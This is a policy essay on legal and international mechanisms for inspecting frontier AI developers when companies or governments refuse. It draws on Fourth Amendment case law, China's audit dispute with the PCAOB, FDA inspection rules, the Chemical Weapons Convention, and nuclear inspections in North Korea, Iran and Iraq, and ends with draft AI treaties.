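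Some businesses don't get even this protection. *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard that found stolen vehicles. The Court reasoned that owners in a closely regulated industry expect less privacy. For such an industry, a warrantless inspection is lawful if it meets three conditions:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
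- Warrantless inspections are necessary to make the regulation work.
- The statute is a fair substitute for a warrant, which means that it tells owners what inspectors may examine and limits the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court kept this exception narrow. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the rule because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. It also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, noting that it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards.

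Frontier AI is not a closely regulated industry today, because the federal government has imposed very little regulation on it. Congress could try to change this by passing a detailed licensing law. The Court observed in *Patel* that nothing about running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public, and the government could argue that frontier AI does. That argument is reasonable but untested, so it would be unwise to build an inspection system that depends on a court accepting it.

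A safer statute would treat entry and remote access separately. It would require a warrant to enter offices and data centres, and set out the grounds for issuing one. The warrant should specify which sites, systems and records inspectors may examine, how long they may stay, and how they must protect what they see. Inspectors could apply for a warrant without telling the company, because advance notice gives staff time to delete logs.

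Remote access to a model resembles a demand for records more than a physical search, so the statute could follow *Patel* and let officials issue an order that the developer can challenge before it faces penalties. The order should specify the model version, the depth of access, the purpose of the tests and a deadline. A court would need to rule within days, and the developer should have to preserve the weights and logs until then. Officials could act without waiting for a ruling in an emergency, such as an ongoing attack by the developer's agents.

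Embedded evaluators are harder to fit into this scheme because they may stay for months, and a warrant normally authorises a limited search. Nuclear regulation is a better model. Federal inspectors work permanently at American nuclear power plants, and operators accept this oversight when they take a licence. A licence for frontier AI could include a similar condition. Using private auditors wouldn't necessarily avoid the constitutional problem, because the Fourth Amendment can also apply to private people who search on the government's instructions.

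### Secret standards and the right to appeal

The informal federal system has few of these protections. Lau and colleagues, citing The Information, noted that in late July the White House shared a draft of its testing standards with the frontier laboratories but not with the public. The objection to vetting models this way is that developers can't know in advance what would make a model unacceptable, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat favoured and disfavoured companies alike. If officials merely discourage a release, they may never issue a written decision that a court could review.

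The danger grows if the government backs its advice with export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the public comment and judicial review that usually apply to agency action. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but it couldn't challenge the decision as arbitrary, the way it could with most regulators.

Defenders of confidential vetting can reply that the June order rules out compulsory licences, so there is no formal refusal for developers to appeal. They also have good reasons for some secrecy, since published test questions could end up in training data and a report on how a model helps with a cyberattack could help attackers. Gottheimer adds that private testing organisations lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. A full hearing before every release would also take longer than the 30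 days the order allows.

This reply justifies secret questions and classified results, but not secret rules. The government could publish the kinds of capability it tests for, the level of risk at which it would object and the name of the official who decides. It could give the developer written reasons, classified if necessary, and a quick appeal to a judge who can see the classified evidence. The sponsors of SAFE promise "strong government oversight and due process", according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). If they keep that promise, a developer would have more protection under their compulsory system than it has under the voluntary one.

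## Refusal across borders, and inspection as a condition of market access

A government may regulate what foreign developers sell in its own market, but it may not enforce its law on another state's territory without that state's permission. Inspectors therefore can't use an American warrant to enter a data centre in Beijing, and European officials can't rely on a European Commission decision to enter one in Texas.

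The classic authority is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested the French officer of the watch and convicted him of manslaughter. France argued that Turkey had no right to try him, but the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, found for Turkey on its president's casting vote. It held that, unless some rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". But a state could apply its law at home to events that happened elsewhere, as Turkey did when it tried the officer in Constantinople.

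Lawyers have since become stricter about the second point, and states now usually look for a real connection to the foreign conduct, such as an effect on their own market. Selling a model to local customers is a very clear connection. The Commission can therefore fine an American developer for refusing access, collect the fine from its European assets and stop its European sales.

Remote access falls between these two powers. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires service providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. The Commission could similarly order a developer to connect evaluators in Brussels to its American servers. The developer's staff would set up the connection, so no European official would exercise power on American soil. But the US government could forbid the developer to comply.

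### Washington asks developers to hold models back from Britain

For a while, UK AISI's experience suggested that a foreign government could test American models without any legal powers. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release.

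By then the US government had intervened. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explained that Anthropic cut off every customer because the order was so hard to apply. The government had issued the order because it feared adversaries could exploit a jailbreak. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Unlike the order to Anthropic, this request had no legal force.

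Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved American organisations only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time the company had left UK AISI out of a pre-release evaluation. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. The company said in its public announcement that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report.

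That month the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. In passages quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. His point that Anthropic hadn't singled out the British was fair, but the institute's job is to see dangerous models early, and it still had no access to this one.

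On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, as Stan noted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before the models went to partners. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

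The security argument has some force, because a model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, whether to repair systems or attack them. But sharing a model with a friendly government's testers is much less risky than releasing it, and allies need time to repair their own systems. When UK AISI tested an earlier version of Mythos, it publicly warned within a week that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*. The institute responded to the reported request by saying that these risks "do not stop at national borders".

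The US government soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, announced the next day that the institute would keep its early access. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he said the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon but didn't list the other models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

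On 1 December, UK AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had completed its hardest simulated network attack. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute tested them without the usual safeguards, which suggests that OpenAI was cooperating. The institute planned to run the same test on other companies' models. By then, no public source had confirmed that it had tested Mythos 5.1.

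Anthropic never said publicly whether it would have shared Mythos 5.1 if the decision had been its own. Its earlier cooperation suggests that it would have, and its announcement suggests that the US government was the obstacle. If so, Anthropic was willing to share the model but didn't because of a request that carried no legal penalty. The June order would have given it good reason to take such a request seriously.

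In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers, and the minister answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Such powers wouldn't necessarily have helped, because Britain could have fined Anthropic but couldn't have cancelled an American export order. To overcome an objection from the developer's home government, a foreign government needs something that the home government wants.

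### How US inspectors reached Chinese audit files

After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the US, including firms based abroad. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept the PCAOB from freely inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and the risk that audit files contained state secrets.

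American regulators first tried to punish the auditors. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting networks for withholding audit papers. In 2014 a judge ordered four of the affiliates suspended for six months, and the following year they settled for $500,000 each. But the firms said Chinese law forbade them to hand over the papers, so the SEC was pressuring people who couldn't give it what it wanted.

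Congress shifted the main penalty for blocked inspections from auditors to the companies they audited after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted in 2020 that employees had invented sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on 18 December 2020, required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign authority's position kept the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. The Act threatened roughly 260 Chinese companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and with them Beijing's access to American investors.

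In December 2021 the PCAOB determined that it couldn't inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. This meant the first trading bans could come in early 2024, and the Senate had already voted to bring them forward by a year. On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. According to the PCAOB, the agreement let it choose any firm and any audit without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete files and interview anyone who had worked on an audit. Inspectors could view some sensitive data, such as personal information, but not copy it.

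The Chinese regulator described the deal differently, saying the Americans would get documents through the Chinese side and conduct interviews with Chinese participation. Two weeks before the agreement, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Officials may have wanted to keep the most sensitive companies away from the inspectors, though the companies gave commercial reasons for leaving.

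To test whether the signed agreement gave it real access, the PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. It chose some audits of state-owned companies and of businesses in sensitive industries, where obstruction was most likely. It withdrew its finding against China on 15 December 2022, only after its inspectors had received everything they asked for. Two weeks later Congress cut the waiting period from three years to two, so a new refusal would lead to a ban sooner.

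In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, all four by KPMG and three of the four by PwC. In all seven, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The companies' accounts may still have been accurate, and inspectors choose risky audits, so the result can't be generalized to all Chinese audits. The PCAOB also said it often finds many problems on its first visit to a country. But investors had relied on these auditors for years, and nobody outside China could have found these weaknesses without the files.

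### Drugs from factories that refuse inspection

American drug law puts similar pressure on individual factories. Since 2012 it has treated a drug as adulterated if the owner, operator or agent of a factory that made or handled it "delays, denies, or limits an inspection" or refuses to let inspectors in. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't have to find anything wrong with the drug itself. Selling an adulterated drug in the US is illegal, and the FDA can stop a shipment that merely appears to be adulterated.

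The FDA's guidance also covers refusals that stop short of denying inspectors entry. A factory breaks the rule if, without a reasonable explanation, it rejects a proposed inspection date, ignores the FDA's attempts to arrange a visit or stops production so that inspectors can't watch it. In a 2016 warning letter to the Japanese company Nippon Fine Chemical, the FDA said that employees had physically blocked an investigator from part of a laboratory. An AI law with similar wording would cover the slow replies and unanswered requests that currently leave little record of a refusal.

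The US drug rule applies when a foreign factory's owner, operator or agent refuses inspection, but not when its government does. US food law has covered both since 2011. The FDA must refuse entry to food if either the foreign factory or its government won't admit US inspectors, and failing to admit them within 24 hours of a request counts as a refusal. The food rule is the better model for AI because it would cover cases where the developer is willing to be inspected but its government won't allow it.

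The drug system also has weaknesses that an AI inspectorate should avoid. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FDA announced most foreign inspections in advance, sometimes by up to 12 weeks, which gives factories time to clean up. In 2025 ProPublica reported that the FDA had exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients from import bans on foreign factories, mainly to prevent shortages. Those bans were for poor quality rather than for refusing inspection, but a government that depends on a foreign AI model would also be tempted to exempt it.

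### When exclusion should change a refuser's mind

Both precedents worked by making refusal cost more than inspection. A simple model gives the conditions for this. Let *V* be what the market is worth to the refuser, and *e* the share of that value that a ban would really take away. Let *r* be the chance of a ban if the refuser keeps inspectors out, *a* the chance of a ban even if it lets them in, and *C* the cost of admitting them, including lost secrets and trouble with its own government. Admitting the inspectors is worthwhile if

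(r − a) × e × V > C.

Suppose a market is worth $5 billion to a developer and a ban would take away 80% of that, or $4 billion. If refusing inspection makes a ban 60% likely and letting inspectors in lowers the risk to 10%, letting them in saves an expected 0.5 × $4 billion, or $2 billion. A developer that values its secrets at $3 billion would still refuse.

The refuser therefore has to need the market, and the government must be able to keep the product out. The refuser must also believe that refusal will lead to a ban and that cooperation will prevent one. China had reason to believe both because the American statute required a ban and specified exactly what would trigger it. The inspecting government must also be able to verify that it received full access. Otherwise the refuser can show inspectors a harmless part of its operation and keep its access to the market.

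### An American developer in Europe

OpenAI or Anthropic would lose a lot by leaving Europe. A European ban on a hosted model would also be fairly effective, because the developer could close European accounts and most companies wouldn't risk using a banned service through a disguised connection.

The Commission might not use its power to order a withdrawal. European companies build products on American models, so a ban would hurt them too, much as a drug ban can cause a shortage. President Trump has also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American technology companies. A developer might reasonably expect a fine and a long negotiation instead of a ban.

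Cooperating could also harm a developer. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, and what its evaluators find could lead to a penalty. Developers would risk far more by cooperating if the US government forbade access. In June Anthropic withdrew its best models from every customer in the world to comply with an American order, so the prospect of losing the European market alone probably wouldn't persuade it to defy one. The threat of losing that market should therefore work when only the developer objects. If the US government objects, Europe also needs leverage over that government, and no European law yet threatens it with any loss for blocking inspection.

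Verification is the remaining problem, because officials can't visit an American data centre without American permission. As a condition of market access, the Commission could require developers to serve European customers from data centres in Europe, where EU law applies. Inspectors could then check that the model they tested was the one in use. But the developer would have to send its weights abroad, and the US could block that with export controls.

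### Chinese developers and open weights in the United States

The United States could threaten a Chinese developer more credibly, since few people in Washington would mind losing its products. But it would have trouble convincing the developer that cooperation would prevent a ban. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on a plan to protect American users' data, which included outside review of its source code. Congress still passed a law in 2024 requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. A Chinese AI developer might conclude that it would be banned even after letting inspectors learn its secrets.

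Washington has also used some of its leverage already. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports of American technology to Zhipu, now called Z.ai, so Washington can no longer threaten the company with that penalty. Chinese law also requires companies to get official approval before they hand data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies, so Beijing would have to agree, as it did for the audits.

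The stock market might still provide leverage over large Chinese technology groups listed in New York, such as Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Congress could extend the audit law's approach by making AI inspection a condition of listing. But the threat of delisting has weakened since 2022, because Alibaba and others have strengthened their Hong Kong listings and could more easily move their shareholders there.

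Open weights make exclusion much harder. A ban can stop American cloud companies from hosting a model and law-abiding businesses from using it, but downloaded copies survive, so *e* falls sharply. The market may also be worth little to the developer, who earns nothing directly when someone runs a free copy. A ban would be least effective against the users who most worry safety officials, since a criminal planning a cyberattack is unlikely to obey it.

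On the other hand, inspectors have less to ask for, since anyone can test the weights without permission. This may help explain why the White House planned to review closed models and not open ones, as reported in GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. The US would still need the developer's training data, its records of which chips it used, and access to any stronger model it has kept for itself. The US could offer the developer permission to sell hosted services to American companies in exchange, which would work if the developer wants their business enough to open its records. Banning the downloadable model would be a poor way to get the same information and access.

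## International inspection when a state refuses

Economic pressure can persuade a government to admit inspectors, as it did with China's audit files, but the inspectors still need a legal right to enter. A state can grant that right by promising in a treaty to admit inspectors whenever another member asks, or by agreeing to a single visit. The UN Security Council can also order a state to let inspectors in, and the UN Charter obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions.

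Consent to a single visit settles little beyond the site visited. In the late 1990s, American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea let an American team in in May 1999, after Washington promised more food aid, and the team found an empty tunnel complex. The visit answered the question about Kumchang-ri but gave the Americans no right to inspect other sites.

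A Security Council order is stronger, but any of the five permanent members, including the US and China, can veto it. The Council could order a smaller country to open its data centres, but it couldn't order an inspection of OpenAI or DeepSeek if the developer's home government objected.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best example of consent given in advance. It had 193 member states as of December 2025, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. Under its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory, which that member agreed to allow when it joined. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors.

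The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council, naming the site and explaining its suspicion. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

The timetable is in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*:

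- The director-general tells the accused state which site the team will inspect, at least 12 hours before the team reaches the border.
- The state must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival.
- If the two sides disagree about where the edge is, they can negotiate there for up to 72 hours.
- The state must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.

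The accused state may therefore have five days to remove evidence. Inspectors can spend part of that time photographing the exits and checking goods vehicles, but they can't search people or private cars leaving the site. These limits are tolerable for chemical weapons, which are bulky and leave traces in soil and on walls, but they would be a serious gap in an AI treaty because someone could carry a model out on a pocket-sized drive.

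Once inside, the inspectors work under "managed access", which lets the state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Site staff may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering them all. The state must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons, perhaps by lifting part of a cover. Logging off computers does limited harm to the inspection of a chemical plant, because inspectors can still take samples, but it would hide most of the evidence at an AI developer.

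The Convention lets states take account of their own constitutional limits on searches, but it gives them no right to refuse a challenge inspection outright. In the 1998 law that implemented the Convention, Congress nevertheless let the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. An American negotiator seeking unrestricted access to Chinese data centres would have trouble justifying that exception.

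As of July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW's staff train for one every year, but 51 members hadn't named the airport or border crossing where a team would arrive. The staff also can't start an investigation themselves, as the director-general reminded members in a statement (OPCW, 2025).

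In April 2018, the US and its allies bombed Syrian sites after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. But a government that requests one has to reveal some of its intelligence, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Governments have preferred special missions with narrower mandates, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has sent to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and Britain.

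Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, who use Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements, offer another explanation in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They claim that states tend not to invoke challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful patron, but publish no figures for this. Syria fits the claim, since Russia used its veto in 2017 to end a joint UN–OPCW investigation of chemical attacks there. But nobody has challenged a state without a patron either, so patronage can't be the whole explanation.

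The database's figures on who does the inspecting are more reliable. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. International bodies run only 21% of the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 challenge verifications. States that inspect each other run the other four. This makes sense, because a government can dismiss a rival's accusation more easily than a neutral body's finding. But the database records what treaties provide for, so an unused right counts as much as one used every month. Thirteen is also a small number, and both analyses came out of a two-day research event.

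### North Korea and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar power called the special inspection, which lets it ask to see places a state hasn't declared. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation. IAEA inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex and measured americium-241, an isotope that builds up as plutonium ages. The samples were of several ages, so North Korea must have separated plutonium more than once. American satellites had also photographed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, which could have shown how much plutonium was missing.

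On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea said they were military and refused. The agency's board gave it a month to comply, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported the country to the Security Council, but the resolution the Council passed in May, with China abstaining, only called on North Korea to reconsider.

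North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the US to freeze its plutonium production, and the deal postponed the disputed inspection for years. Inspectors never reached the two sites. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

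The inspectors did well to expose a false declaration with a few dust samples. But they couldn't measure the missing plutonium without entering the sites, and the Council wasn't willing to force access. The freeze was still worthwhile because it stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. A refusal can lead to a useful negotiation even if the inspectors never get in.

Iran has restricted inspectors without leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the US bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, and in September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to restore wider access. Iran declared that agreement void in November, after the agency's board demanded information about the bombed sites and the enriched uranium.

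By then the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's most sensitive uranium for five months. It estimated that before the attacks Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Iran argued that the normal inspection rules don't cover bombed sites, and it accused the agency of helping to justify the attack. Even if that accusation is false, a state that expects more bombing has a reason to hide its uranium from inspectors.

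### Iraq and Syria under Security Council orders

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its long-range missiles and any nuclear weapons programme. Iraq, defeated and under severe sanctions, had little choice but to accept. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), carried out inspections alongside the IAEA.

Iraq resisted inspection from the start. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks loaded with uranium enrichment equipment. In September Iraqi officials held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days for refusing to return documents about a secret nuclear weapons programme.

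UNSCOM still supervised the destruction of 48 missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. It also traced imports of bacterial growth medium that Iraq couldn't explain, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons. No other inspectors discussed here achieved as much in an unwilling state. UNSCOM's inspectors had the authority to go anywhere, years to work, and the backing of sanctions that would stay in place until they were satisfied.

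To find out how Iraq was hiding weapons, UNSCOM intercepted the radio traffic of its security services, which also protected Saddam Hussein. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the US had used the operation for its own intelligence. According to the *Washington Post*, American agents had also hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without the commission's permission. The reports gave Iraq evidence for its long-standing accusation that the inspectors were spying.

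The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country for failing to cooperate, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. The UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. Between November 2002 and March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and supervised the destruction of most of them, but found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

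The US and Britain invaded anyway. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and abandoned its biological programme by the mid-1990s. Iraq had destroyed many of the weapons secretly, so it couldn't prove later that they were gone. Saddam also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have such weapons, and his security services had their own reasons to keep foreigners away from him. American and British officials interpreted the obstruction and the missing records as signs of hidden weapons.

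Even some of Iraq's attempts to comply were misinterpreted. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, played the Security Council a recording of an Iraqi officer ordering the removal of the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions, and presented it as evidence of concealment. The US military's Iraqi Perspectives Project, which studied captured records after the war, concluded that Iraq had been trying to make sure it obeyed the UN.

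Syria also obstructed inspectors, and it really was hiding weapons. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American strikes, and Security Council resolution 2118 required it to cooperate. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, but inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. They raised 26 issues and settled only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

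Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let the inspectors in. The OPCW now has information about more than 100 undeclared places that may have been part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. In May 2026 its team found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including bombs and rockets. The OPCW had known for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but it did not find out where the weapons were until the government changed.

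Iraq and Syria had both failed to account for weapons they once had, so inspectors in both countries faced similar evidence. An AI inspectorate that finds missing logs or a locked room should therefore report what it found and what it would need to see to resolve the question, without reporting a hidden training run.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

No treaty yet gives foreign inspectors a right to enter an AI developer's laboratory. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a proposed treaty that the US and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing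 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility.

They modelled its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but changed several important details.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council's decision | Inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it | Inspection needs consensus |
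| Can the accused vote? | No | Article X doesn't prevent it |
| Deadline for access | 108 hours after the team arrives in the country | 24 hours after the council calls for the inspection |
| Who approves the inspectors | The director-general picks the team, with no nationals of either side | Both the accuser and the accused |
| People leaving the site | Inspectors can't search them | Officials may inspect them |
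| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each party's territory |

The shorter deadline is a real improvement. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run cluster might achieve half of that. The time a training run takes is

T = C / (N × 5 × 10¹⁴),

where C is the number of operations and N is the number of chips. A cluster of 5,000 chips would complete 10²⁴ operations in about 111 hours. On the Convention's timetable, it could do nearly all of a prohibited run between the inspectors' arrival and the deadline for access. To finish within 24 hours, it would need about 23,000 chips.

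The voting rule is a serious mistake. The executive council would begin with two members, the US and China. If approval requires consensus and the accused member can vote, either country could veto every inspection of itself, and the 24-hour deadline would never start.

The annual limit already protects both countries from harassment, so the council's approval is unnecessary. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year without a council's approval. An AI treaty could do the same, though choosing the right number would still be hard. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that year didn't ban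 underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

A state could also use the rule on inspectors to obstruct an inspection. In 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its agreement with the agency allowed. The draft calls for lists of approved inspectors, which would help if a state couldn't remove names after an accusation, so Article X should explicitly prohibit such removals.

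If a party refuses access after the council has approved an inspection, the others can impose more monitoring, call for sanctions or, as a last resort, take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. The threat of these attacks might deter some refusals, but it creates the problem seen in Iran, because a government that thinks its data centres might become targets will be reluctant to show foreign inspectors where they are and how they work.

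A state that never joined the treaty would have no duty to admit inspectors, because a treaty doesn't bind a state without its consent. The draft would stop members from selling AI chips to such a state, which gives it a reason to join. The draft would also let members use force against that state, citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about how imminent an attack must be before a state can respond, but training a model isn't an armed attack on any ordinary interpretation. Members could promise not to treat such a strike as aggression, but that promise wouldn't bind the state they attacked, because it wouldn't have agreed to it.

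### Inspectors inside whole laboratories

Challenge inspectors arrive after someone has become suspicious. But *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes keeping American and Chinese inspectors in the other country's leading AI companies at all times. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but they couldn't change anything. AI agents would help them search the material for violations.

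Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety think this would be enough to enforce limits that a chip monitor couldn't check, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own. They are probably right about companies that cooperate, because an inspector who can read the code and talk to the engineers is much more likely to understand an experiment than one who sees only how much electricity it used.

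Choussat and Khoja's plan would also be far more intrusive than its Cold War precedents. Under a 1987 US-Soviet treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe. They checked the vehicles that left, but the treaty didn't let them inside the factory. Choussat and Khoja compare their plan to inspectors counting warheads by hand, but an inspector can count warheads without reading the designs. Their plan would show a rival government OpenAI's Slack messages, which OpenAI doesn't let even its invited assessors read.

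Choussat and Khoja reply that the companies' secrets are already easy to steal, because staff change jobs, spies can bribe insiders and hackers can break in. This is partly true, but the plan would give away much more than thieves now take. A spy gets some of a company's secrets some of the time. Inspectors would need a complete and continuous view to be sure that nobody was breaking the rules, and China wouldn't need inspectors if it already had that view of American developers.

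The plan's great advantage over challenge inspections is that a refusal would be obvious. A government would have to expel inspectors who were already there, as North Korea did in 2002, and the date would be public. If the US or China expelled inspectors or never agreed to the plan, Choussat and Khoja's fallback is export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. These could slow the refuser down, but they wouldn't reveal what it was building, and they could start the kind of conflict the plan was meant to prevent.

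The inspectors would be of little use against a secret laboratory or a state outside the agreement. Choussat and Khoja propose searching for hidden computing by comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips that companies declare, and by checking satellite images and electricity use. The sales records would reveal less about a country that makes its own AI chips, as China has begun to do.

### Automatic triggers

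Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global network that would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, along with reports that developers send voluntarily. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse a powerful rival or its friends.

This addresses the problem that has kept the chemical challenge inspection unused, but it doesn't guarantee inspectors access. A state that would refuse another government's request can also refuse an automated one. It could also stop sending the voluntary reports. The rules should therefore treat missing data as a trigger, or the easiest way to avoid an inspection would be to switch off the monitor. A state outside the treaty would send no reports at all, so others would have to rely on what they could learn from outside the country.

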